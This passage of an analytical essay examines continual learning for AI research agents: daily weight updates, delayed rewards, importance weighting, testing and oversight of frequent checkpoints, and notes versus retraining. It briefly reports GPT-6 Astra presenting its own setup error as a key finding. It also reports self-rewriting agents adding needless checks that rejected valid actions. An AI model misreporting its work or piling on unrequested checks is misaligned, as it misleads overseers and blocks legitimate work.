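Replacing the base model makes individual learning more expensive but not pointless, because the company could save the agent's records and repeat the training on each new model. Over a year there would be five replacements, on days 70, 140, 210, 280 and 350. Retraining the agent on its whole history each time would take 70 + 140 + 210 + 280 + 350 = 1,050 days' worth of lessons, on top of the 365 days' worth that the agent learned as it worked. That is almost four times as much training as with a base model that never changed. The company could reduce the cost by dropping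 lessons that were no longer relevant, and a more capable model might learn more from the same records.

New models also lack private information, such as a fault in one company's data-loading software, and even their public information is fairly old. With the cutoffs above, GPT-6 Astra's most recent training data was about four months old at release, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was about six months old. Releasing models more often wouldn't help with this unless developers also trained them on newer data. Hammond's argument therefore depends heavily on the agent being able to get recent and private facts from its context window.

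The objection has less force against rolling updates, because each update is a new shared model, so nobody has to transfer a thousand agents' separate lessons to it. The value of rolling updates depends on how much a company gains from having the improvements sooner. If it replaces its research model every 70 days, the weights its agents use are 35 days old on average. Weekly updates would reduce that average age by 31.5 days, to 3.5 days, and daily updates would reduce it by only three more, to half a day.

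If training improves the model steadily and each update is good enough to use, a developer could get about nine-tenths of the benefit of OpenBrain's daily schedule by updating weekly, and would have seven times as long to test each checkpoint. The extra delay, three days on average, would matter more to a company whose research was already moving several times faster than today's, as OpenBrain's is when it adopts the daily schedule.

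## What would continuous training of research agents require?

Frequent updates are useful only if each one makes the agents better at research. To train agents this way, a company needs a reason to make the effort, a reward that reflects good research, a way to train on records produced by older versions of the model, enough chips to train the agents while they work, and tests fast enough to check each update.

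### Rewards that come late

An agent repairing a program gets its reward within minutes, when the tests pass or fail. Suppose a research agent instead spends three days finding out whether a new way of cleaning data makes small models learn faster. It makes perhaps 200 decisions, such as which datasets to use and when to stop a run that looks bad, but gets only one result at the end. If that result earns a reward of 1, simple RL makes all 200 decisions more likely, including mistakes that happened to do no harm.

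Over many projects, mistakes become distinguishable from good decisions because they occur more often in projects that fail, but this can take a very large number of projects. If running a small pilot experiment first raises the chance of a useful result from 50% to 55%, the company would need about 1,560 projects with a pilot and as many without to reliably distinguish the difference from chance. A thousand agents that each finished a project every three days would supply those in about ten days if every project involved the same choice, but few research decisions are that uniform. When an experiment involves a month-long training run, a company that replaces its model daily will have done so 30 times before the result comes in.

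If an experiment is short enough to repeat, the company can isolate the effect of a decision, such as whether to run the pilot. It can save the project's complete state and restart from there, say eight times with the pilot and eight times without.

It could also have a judge score the decision itself. Anthropic has tried something similar as a test, which Ojha describes in *The Capitalist's Conscience*. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had gone somewhat off course, gave Claude models the record up to that point and had them propose a next step. In November 2025, a judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal to the person's actual next step 51% of the time. By April 2026, the figure was 64% for a newer model, Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked moments where the person's choice left room for improvement, the test doesn't show that the models were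 better researchers. A major advantage of using such a score as a reward is that it would be available immediately. But it would measure whether a proposal looks good to the judge, so training on it could produce proposals that look good but don't work.

### Could the model grade its own research?

The cheapest way to judge an agent's work would be to have the model do it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has useful evidence on this from testing models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing research and writing short reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch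 sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the November round included newer models, and that again none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month, so the averages may soon be out of date. The kinds of mistake are more informative. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

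That last habit would be especially damaging in a training loop, because a model that rates its own work too highly would reward whatever it already does, and each update would strengthen the habit. In an experiment from the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If it had also graded the study, it might have rewarded itself for reporting its own setup error as a discovery.

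However, a grader can have more information than the agent did. A second program that checked the logs for empty answers would have easily caught this fault. Models are also more reliable on well-defined work. Fable 5.1 produced acceptable charts in one try so often that Hong and colleagues removed the basic charting task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A company could therefore have models check that the code ran as described and that the tables match the logs, while people judge whether the conclusions follow.

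People could do a fair amount of the grading. A thousand agents that each hand in a report every three days produce about 333 reports a day. At an hour per report, grading them would occupy 42 people full time. A frontier developer could afford that, but the graders would have to be good researchers, who have other work to do, and an hour may not be enough to find a subtle bug.

So as of December 2026, models can't be trusted to grade open-ended research by themselves. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, made a similar point in Patel's podcast discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Asked why the world might still not have superintelligence in 2036, he mentioned that models might not be able to check themselves well enough, which would hold research back however much code they could write.

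### Practice tasks beside the real projects

Most of these problems are smaller if the company trains agents on research tasks built for training and runs its real projects separately. It might ask agents to make a small model reach a given score in less computing time, or to find a fault planted in the training code. It could also give them the central question of a finished but unpublished paper and have the paper's authors grade the answers.

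| | Practice tasks | Real projects |
|---|---|---|
| When the reward arrives | Minutes to hours | Days to months |
| Attempts at the same task | As many as the company can pay for | Usually one |
| Source of the score | An automatic test, or people who know the answer | Researchers' opinions and later results |
| Main weakness | The skills may not carry over to real work | Few results, each hard to interpret |

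Developers can already train on tasks like these, so this version of the reward requirement is largely met. How much the practice helps is uncertain. In the same discussion, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a persistent gap remains between its performance there and in real work. He thought this unlikely because RL already produces some skills that carry over. Epoch's results are compatible with both possibilities. The models did best on coding and data analysis, which are easy to turn into scored tasks, and worst on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

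Choosing what to work on is probably the hardest skill to practise on ready-made tasks, because whoever builds the task has already decided that the question is worth asking. A company could have its agents choose among questions from two years ago and score their choices by what turned out to matter, but if the model was trained on recent text, its training data may already include the outcomes.

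### Records from older versions of the model

Even with a good reward, long projects would be hard to train on. The policy gradient formula that Cursor uses for Tab assumes that the current model produced the data. If a company updated its agent daily, a three-day project would break that assumption. Three different versions would do the work from Monday to Wednesday, and the company would be training a fourth when the result arrived on Thursday.

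The standard correction is importance weighting, which counts each record more heavily if the new model is more likely to produce it than the old one was, and less heavily if it is less likely. Suppose the old version ran a pilot in half of its projects, while the new version would do so in 80%. For simplicity, suppose also that projects with a pilot always earn 1 and the others earn 0. The old records have an average reward of 0.5, although the new version would earn 0.8. The weight for a project with a pilot is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and for one without it is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average is

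0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0.8

which is correct, even though the new version hasn't run a single project.

This works well for one decision. But a trajectory contains thousands of tokens, and its weight is the product of a ratio for every token:

r = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the token at position t, sₜ is everything that came before it, and π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new and old versions give the token. If the new version makes each token 0.1% more likely, the ratio over 10,000 tokens is 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000. If it makes each token 0.1% less likely, the ratio is about 1/22,000. In a batch of 1,000 trajectories, one with a weight of 22,000 would account for 96% of the total weight if all the others had a weight of 1, so the update would depend almost entirely on that trajectory. A three-day project might run to a million tokens, in which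 case a change of 0.001% per token would give the same ratio.

The example is an unfavourable case, because in practice some tokens become more likely and others less likely, and these changes partly cancel out. If every token's probability shifted up or down by 0.1% at random, the ratio over 10,000 tokens would usually stay between 0.8 and 1.2. But training favours certain ways of working throughout an attempt, so the shifts aren't random and many of them go in the same direction.

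A record written by several versions of the model is no harder to weight than a record written by one, because the system saves each token's probability at the time of writing and uses it as the denominator of the ratio. The difficulty comes from multiplying so many ratios together.

Common RL methods avoid the product. GRPO and PPO, the older method on which it builds, calculate a separate ratio rₜ for each token and limit its influence. Training maximises the average of

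min(rₜA, clip(rₜ, 0.8, 1.2) A)

where A is the advantage, meaning how much better or worse the attempt did than expected, and "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2 with the nearer limit. (Developers can choose other limits.) Suppose a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 0.10 when the agent wrote it. If the new version gives it 0.11, the ratio is 1.1 and training can raise it further. At 0.13 the ratio is 1.3, which is over the limit, so this record no longer pushes the probability up. No single token can then dominate the update.

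Clipping makes training more stable but doesn't fully correct for old data. Suppose Thursday's version would never have started the plan that Monday's version chose. The tokens from Tuesday and Wednesday may all have ratios close to 1, because Thursday's version would have continued the plan in much the same way, but they train the model for a situation it won't get into again. The older the records, the more training is wasted this way. Self-distillation on old records would have the same weakness, because its on-policy form also needs attempts by the current model.

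### Changing the weights in the middle of a task

In the simplest RL systems, all the chips produce attempts, then all of them train, and then they start again with the new weights. This keeps the data fresh, but training can't start until the slowest attempt finishes. If 99 of 100 attempts take ten minutes and one takes an hour, most of the chips sit idle for 50 minutes. Asynchronous RL lets some chips keep producing attempts while others train, but the data is slightly out of date.

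Two systems from 2025 go further by changing the weights while an attempt is in progress. PipelineRL, from the software company ServiceNow, pauses the model briefly after each training step, loads the new weights and continues from the next token. On 128 chips, it learned about twice as fast as a conventional system. AReaL, from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, trained up to 2.77 times as fast as systems that wait for attempts to finish before updating, with equal or better final performance. AReaL also limits how many versions out of date the data can be, and it uses a modified form of clipping in which the version that generated the data can differ from the version used to limit the size of the update.

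A single attempt in these systems can begin under one version of the model and end under another, as a three-day project would under daily updates. This is good evidence that an agent can keep working through a change of weights. But the experiments used mathematics and coding problems that take minutes, and the changes between versions were small. A daily update might combine thousands of such changes, so a record three versions old could differ much more from what the current model would produce than it did in these experiments.

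A company can avoid most of the problem by updating its agents' weights every few minutes in practice tasks and once a day in real research. Only the records of real projects would then be badly out of date. Developers already have the methods they need to train on practice tasks, but the methods proposed for training directly on projects that last days have not yet been convincingly tested.

### Dividing the chips

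Sending out new weights is the easy part of continuous training. At 100 gigabytes a second, a 2-terabyte checkpoint takes 20 seconds to send, and the 3-terabyte checkpoint in *AI 2027* takes 30. If every server with the 2-terabyte checkpoint passes it on, the number of servers with a copy doubles every 20 seconds. Starting from one server, 1,024 would have it after ten rounds, or 200 seconds, which is about 0.23% of a day.

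Each server also has to update its running jobs. The stored intermediate results for all the text in a job's context window came from the old weights, so AReaL discards them and recalculates them with the new ones. This takes another 20 seconds for a job with 200,000 tokens in its window, on a server that can process 10,000 tokens a second. A server with hundreds of jobs would need longer, but the delay is tolerable if updates happen once a day.

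A bigger question is how many chips should generate attempts and how many should train on them. Suppose one chip can generate 1,000 tokens a second or train on 1,500. Of every 100 chips, 60 should generate and 40 should train, so that both groups handle 60,000 tokens a second. This happens to match the split in *AI 2027*, where three datacenters generate data and two update the model.

The balance between generating and training shifts as hardware improves. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If training speed follows raw capacity, a year of growth at those rates would reduce the share of chips used for generating from 60% to about 46%. Scoring also takes chips, especially when each attempt involves training a small model to test the agent's idea, so the real share for training could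 be much smaller.

A chip used in this way can't also serve customers or run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. The company still needed more compute. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that buying this extra capacity turned a $974 million profit in the second quarter into a $567 million operating loss in the third.

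Frontier developers already pay for long RL runs. A company could deploy a new checkpoint from such a run each day without training more than before, though it would pay extra for transfers, replaying old tasks and testing. Compute would limit how quickly the agents improve, as it does in *AI 2027*, but a large developer already has enough to start.

### Tests that fit into a day

Cursor's tests fit into a five-hour cycle because they mainly check for clear regressions in coding. A frontier developer also has to test whether a new version of its research agent is more dangerous or less honest than the last, which takes longer.

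Some tests take a long time because the task itself does. A company that wants to know whether an agent behaves well throughout a three-day project has to let it work for three days, and more chips won't help. It could still release a new version every day by testing three at once and deploying each one when it passes. But each version is trained from the one before. If Monday's version fails its test on Thursday, Tuesday's and Wednesday's probably share the fault, and the company has to go back to Sunday's and lose at least three days of training. If tests took three weeks, 21 versions would be in testing at any time, and the deployed agents would always be three weeks out of date.

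Detecting rare faults takes many test runs. If an agent does something dangerous in one job out of 10,000, a test of 300 jobs has only a 3% chance of catching it. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 jobs without an incident. Running that many every day at $10 of computing each would cost $300,000 a day, or roughly 0.3% of Anthropic's daily spending on compute. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than having somebody read the suspicious cases and making the test jobs realistic enough to bring out the behaviour at all.

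Outside evaluations take longer still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. A model updated daily would have gone through 78 new versions in that time. Nobody would repeat a study of a whole company for every checkpoint, but even a single study's findings would describe a model that the company had stopped using.

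Less intensive human testing can be much quicker. Hong published hand-graded results for Fable 5.2 eight days after its release. Testing at that speed could support a weekly schedule, with some delay, but not a daily one.

A sensible company would probably test at several levels of detail. It could run automatic checks every day, a larger set every week, and a full assessment whenever the model differed enough from the last version that passed one. This would catch a sudden collapse in coding ability, but it would be worse at catching a gradual change in honesty or a new ability that nobody had thought to test for.

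Developers have trouble noticing new abilities even with months between models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out 113 days after that date. Abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

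Among the technical requirements, frequent updates strain testing most directly. Today, a company can keep up only by testing most versions less thoroughly. It might accept that for closely monitored agents inside a closed network, but not for a product.

### Anthropic's prospectus

The incentive to update research agents quickly depends on how much those agents contribute. Some of the best evidence of their contribution comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. The company submitted the statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later.

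IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) quotes the amendment's new warnings at length in Chinese. Anthropic warns that because it increasingly uses AI to speed up its own research, its models could improve faster than it can develop and check safeguards for them. It has failed to notice large increases in the speed of its research before, and may again recognise one only afterwards. Anthropic says it may soon reach the threshold for dramatic AI-driven progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles severe risks. It bases this on internal measurements and what it expects from its next models. It has concluded that no current model has reached the threshold, though it is still evaluating the data.

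A prospectus is awkward evidence, because the company has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of and commercial reasons to suggest that its technology is about to become far more powerful. METR's outside assessment also suggests that progress is speeding up, but more cautiously. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check these figures properly because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

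Anthropic uses its own models heavily. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*, reports that the company's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, overtook its payroll in April. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as saying that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

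This is a strong reason to give research agents better weights as soon as they are ready, but a weaker reason to update them every day. A weekly schedule would delay improvements by an average of three days, which would be a small loss even at twice the earlier pace of progress.

In the same amendment, Anthropic states that it doesn't intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering a policy change to keep people in control. Daily updates could be compatible with that, since people could still choose the training tasks, set the rewards and decide when to stop. But if a person has to approve every new version based on real evidence, updates can't be more frequent than the tests that provide that evidence.

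## Can notes and long context replace changes to the weights?

A company could avoid some of that testing by keeping the weights fixed. An agent can still get better at a job if the software around it saves what happened and shows the model the relevant parts later. The research agent that lost eleven hours to a skipped file could work this way.

When that first project ends, the agent adds a line about the data-loading fault to its notes file. It also writes a skill file, a reusable set of instructions that can include code. This one has a short script that compares the number of records on disk with the number that reached the model. The full project log goes into a searchable archive.

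A month later, the agent starts a second project to compare two ways of cleaning training data. Its context window now holds only its instructions, the notes file and a one-line description of each skill. After reading the note about the loader's fault, it opens the counting skill and runs the script. One cleaned dataset is split into 25 equal files and the other into 200, so the fault removes 4% of the first and only 0.5% of the second. Without the note, the agent might have compared the two methods on unequal amounts of data. Later it needs a setting from the first project, so it searches the archive and loads 2,000 tokens from a log of a million. This technique is called retrieval.

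An agent can save a lot of context by keeping only short descriptions of its skills there and loading the full files when it needs them. A hundred skill files of 3,000 tokens each would take up 300,000 tokens, while a hundred descriptions of 50 tokens each would take up 5,000.

### The case that this is enough

In August 2025, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered an essay by Patel with *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. Lambert expects language model systems to learn continually, but not the way people do. He compares the industry to engineers turning the Wright brothers' aircraft into a 737, who have no reason to make it more like a bird. In his view, human work depends on a great deal of context and quick thinking, and models are starting to get both. He expected that within 18 months, by February 2027, models would use context well enough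 to seem magical.

In February 2026, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, described something close to our agent's second project. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex task, it looked through his earlier projects on the same machine. It might notice that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months before, and plan for it this time. A software engineer learns such things over weeks of work, so Ball saw this as a kind of on-the-job learning that required no breakthrough.

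The AI researcher Daniel Paleka proposed giving the model a long context and putting all useful feedback in CLAUDE.md, the instruction file that Anthropic's coding agent reads when it starts. When a section of that file gets too long, it is turned into a skill. Paleka thought these two levels were sufficient without any fine-tuning. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay about what happens if no breakthrough arrives, describes a similar approach based on long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation. Mowshowitz made the most testable forecast in February 2026, when he expected skills and context to solve most of continual learning, to be "plenty good enough", and for this to be clear within the year.

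### How much memory a long context takes

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the optimists' argument that if new employees need six months to become useful, perhaps a developer could fit six months of work experience into a model's context window. His first objection is that this takes too much memory.

A model doesn't keep the contents of its window as plain text. In each layer, it stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the layer compares the current position with the stored keys to find which earlier tokens matter, then combines their values. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Patel's example is Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, in which each token takes

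2 lists × 80 layers × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 320 kilobytes. Far less space is available for each token of training data. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights could hold on average only

(70 billion × 16 bits) / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The KV cache uses about 2.6 million bits per token, roughly 35 million times as much.

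That ratio compares storage space and is a poor measure of how much the model has learned. A token takes only about four bytes as text, so much of the 320 kilobytes is working material, and the training data repeats itself a great deal. But the memory has to come from somewhere. A million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the weights themselves. (Llama 3 couldn't accept a window that long, so this is only an illustration.)

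More recent designs compress the cache. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has almost ten times as many weights as Llama 3 70B, but each of its 61 layers stores 576 numbers per token, compared with 2,048 in Llama. At two bytes per number, this comes to about 70 kilobytes per token, or 70 gigabytes for a million tokens.

Sparse attention makes long contexts much faster to use because each layer reads only the stored tokens that seem most relevant, perhaps 2,048 out of a million. The system usually still keeps the other tokens in memory in case it needs them later. To save memory, developers can compact the cache of stored tokens into a much smaller one, but they risk losing a detail that turns out to matter. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested two ways of compressing context on a model with 8 billion weights. The methods made the model more efficient but did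 little to help it learn new tasks.

Compression makes it practical to store a million tokens, but storing an agent's full history still takes a lot of space. If a three-day research project produces a million tokens, six months of projects would produce about 60 million. At 70 kilobytes per token, one agent's history would take up 4.2 terabytes, more than the Agent-2 checkpoint in *AI 2027*.

Windows of that size may arrive sooner than this suggests. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts past growth in context length at 30 times a year, and at that pace a window of 1 million tokens would reach 60 million in about 14 months. But it also says that very long contexts will be too slow or expensive without a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms. A model may also use a long window badly. Patel quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying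 that performance can drop when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones.

The memory argument is weak against notes, because a million tokens stored as text take about 4 megabytes of disk and the agent needs KV cache only for the parts it loads. Patel objects that notes can't convey a skill. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another beginner, who does the same. In his example, no student learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

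### What agents learn from their own records

Experiments in 2026 tested how much agents with fixed weights improve through experience. In *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through sequences of related problems in six fields. One sequence has 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, and the agent scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, someone renames the tables, so part of what the agent has learned is now wrong. To separate learning from ability, the researchers also ran each system on every problem without its earlier experience, and calculated

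gain = (score with experience − score without it) / (maximum score − score without it)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience, a gain of 25% raises its score to 55.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in the context window. When it kept a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. A system that maintained a playbook of lessons cost the most to run and gained only 8.6%. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

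*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Claude Opus 5.5, playing through a coding agent that could save and read files, scored 23 points higher in its last few rounds than in its first few. Its best scores averaged 80.1 out of 100, close to the top human player's 84.3, and its average over all rounds was higher than that player's (61.0 compared with 53.5).

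The gain from keeping records depended on how the agent could use them. Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4 points when a program pasted the full record of earlier rounds into its prompt, and about the same when it received written lessons instead. It gained 21.3 points in the coding agent, where it could decide when to look back at earlier results or run a calculation. This supports Ball's observation that a capable agent benefits when it can search its past work. Summaries can also mislead an agent. After one combination failed in a game about making gems, a system wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

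Work that builds on itself over a longer period is harder. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and later levels draw on experience from earlier ones. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. A system that fails one level never reaches the next, so these figures reflect general ability as well as learning.

Mowshowitz was right that agents with fixed weights can learn a useful amount. But by December 2026, it wasn't clear that this was "plenty good enough" for a job that lasts months.

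### When notes make an agent worse

Leaving the weights alone prevents catastrophic forgetting inside the network, but an agent can still get worse as its notes change. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, studied this using the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next with its weights fixed. Over 12 rounds, the model repaired small programs with nine kinds of fault between them, some of which came back in later rounds. After each round, it could propose a note of up to 360 characters. The system accepted the note only if it improved results on new problems of the current kind without harming results on earlier kinds.

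In each of eight runs, the system accepted one note, about faults at the boundaries of a range. These notes raised the score on boundary problems by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered it by 0.46 on problems with missing values and by 0.12 to 0.23 on three other kinds. The acceptance test couldn't detect these losses because the model hadn't yet been given those kinds of problem. Cheng and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if the model had seen each note only on the kind of problem that produced it. They also ran a larger experiment in which notes could accumulate over all 12 rounds.

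| Notes the model saw | Average score, 8 runs | Average score, 27 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.775 | 0.793 |
| One note for every kind of problem | 0.713 | 0.785 |
| A separate note for each kind | 0.816 | 0.848 |

The separate notes worked well because the system was given each problem's type. When a program had to identify the type instead, the average in the larger experiment fell to 0.810. Deliberately giving the model the wrong notes lowered its final test score to 0.686, compared with 0.764 without notes and 0.862 with the right ones. A research agent has no official label for each problem, so it can easily apply a good lesson to the wrong problem. For example, after the skipped file, our agent might spend the first hour of every project counting records, even when the fault is obviously elsewhere.

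Two other results limit what we can conclude from the experiment about frontier agents. The model returned 17 times to a kind of problem it already had a note for, but the system never accepted a better version of a note, so the notes accumulated without improving. Also, a note helps only if it contains something the model wouldn't have done anyway, and GPT-OSS-120B already scored 0.909 without notes. Separate notes raised its score only to 0.914, which could be chance.

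Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, found smaller losses when space for notes was limited. GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o mini built up strategy notes on some areas of mathematics and then moved on to others, adding, revising and deleting notes as they went. Average accuracy on the old areas fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. When the system protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful, it fell only to 83.3%.

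In the same study, agents rewrote their workflows (the steps and prompts they follow) after failing difficult customer-service tasks. They kept adding checks, each of which made sense given the failure that prompted it. Eventually the checks rejected valid actions and ended tasks that the agents could have rescued. With GPT-5.1, the final workflow solved 41.8% of simple tasks, compared with 52.8% for a version that had to preserve the main features of the original. A company can avoid much of this by keeping old versions and testing each change on old tasks, as it would with weights. Restoring a text file is also much easier than retraining a model.

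### Facts, skills and the incentive to train

Several of these results, and some from earlier experiments, suggest that notes work better for facts than for skills. For facts about recent natural disasters, having the right article in context worked slightly better than self-distillation. But in the CLaaS experiment, where the skill was resisting manipulative users, training raised the final score a lot, while examples in context didn't improve it.

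*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared both approaches on the same 8-billion-weight model and found a similar division. When the model learned tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, a method that rewrote its prompt gained a lot on the financial questions, then lost almost all of that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only one of the eight methods to finish at or above its starting score on all three. But when facts on Wikipedia changed, rewriting the prompt worked best for learning the new ones, and self-distillation halved the model's score on facts that hadn't changed. The division isn't absolute, since a playbook also raised a larger model's success rate on chains of three linked steps in an email program from 32.4% to 46.5%.

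Much of what a research agent learns on the job can go in a note, including which software is faulty, what the team has already tried and how to run a particular test. Judgement is harder to write down. Our agent could note that it should have checked the data sooner, but an experienced researcher might have stopped after one hour because the results looked wrong, and would struggle to explain exactly why. It is also hard to write down how to choose the most informative experiment or when to abandon an idea. An agent can also know a rule without being able to use it well. In one of Li and colleagues' games, an agent learned which rooms of a haunted inn were safe for which guests, but didn't plan ahead and left a later guest with nowhere to stay.

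Training on live work might not supply the missing judgement either. Models are still weak at designing experiments after enormous amounts of training, and no experiment cited here compared the two approaches on research. Better general training could also make an agent better at using its notes, as Lambert expects.

For a developer, notes remove much of the reason to train each agent individually. They are cheap, people can read and correct them, and they still work when a new base model arrives ten weeks later. They also let every agent use the same weights. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that serving separate weights to a single user could be more than a hundred times less efficient, although a large company with many agents could share its own version efficiently. A developer's research agents would be like that company's agents, which favours one shared research model over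 a separate model for each agent.

The incentive to train the shared model on live work is stronger. Patel estimates that a developer uses 30% to 50% of its computing power to run models, and he considers it a waste that so little of this work improves them. Developers also have a commercial motive, because a customer can take text notes to a competitor but would have to start again if the AI's months of experience were in its weights.

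Good notes would also help with that training, because self-distillation depends on them. A developer could collect the lessons that many agents found useful, check them and train the next shared checkpoint to act on them without the text in context. A lesson such as "Count the records before changing the learning rate" might be worth training into the model. The record of the skipped file should stay in the notes, since an engineer may fix the loader next week, and deleting one line is much easier than removing a fact from a model's weights.

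## Is continual learning the bottleneck to AGI, and when do forecasters expect it?

Patel's case against relying on notes was part of a larger argument about how soon AGI will arrive. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that models are less useful than their test scores suggest because they can't build up skill in a job as a human employee does.

He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small language-model tools for his podcast to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips to post and help write essays. These short, text-only tasks should have suited the models well, but he rated the results 5 out of 10 and still hired people for the work. A model's first attempt might be better than an average person's, but the model would not have improved by its hundredth.

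Suppose a new human editor starts at 3 out of 10 and improves by a point a month. The editor matches the model's score of 5 after two months and reaches 9 after six. The model would have scored higher if the two had been tested only on their first day.

Patel first used his saxophone comparison in this essay, where he applied it to prompts. A user who keeps rewriting a prompt is like a teacher who gives each new beginner longer written instructions but never lets anyone practise. Models do adapt within a session, and Patel found that their suggestions for an essay improved once he had rewritten a few paragraphs himself, but by the next session they had lost what they had learned. Summaries of earlier work were unreliable too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

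Patel therefore expected AI to change the economy more slowly than many researchers did. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that even if AI progress stopped, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each task. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his audience and preferences as well as a human editor would.

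He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, which would take a competent manager a week. So he didn't think an AI needed human-like learning to finish a long and messy project. He expected the larger effects to come afterwards, when copies doing different jobs could pool what they had learned. One model would in effect be learning every job at once, and might become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms.

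Others also saw continual learning as a major gap. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to work through the problems with AI agents. These included limited intelligence and poor computer use as well as a lack of continual learning, so his estimate isn't for continual learning alone. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article from the same month, scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a range of broad abilities. Long-term memory storage was the only one in which both scored zero, even though GPT-5 came out more than two years after GPT-4. According to the article, ordinary engineering could probably close the other gaps, but this one needed a breakthrough, which might be a fairly standard one, comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview.

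### Replies to Patel

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay and also expected dramatic change around 2032. But in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he argued that the gap between models and people was one of degree. He suggested that people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles RL. The feedback can come from a colleague or from their own judgment. AI could learn the same way, but it judged its own work less reliably and learned less from each attempt. He thought both were improving.

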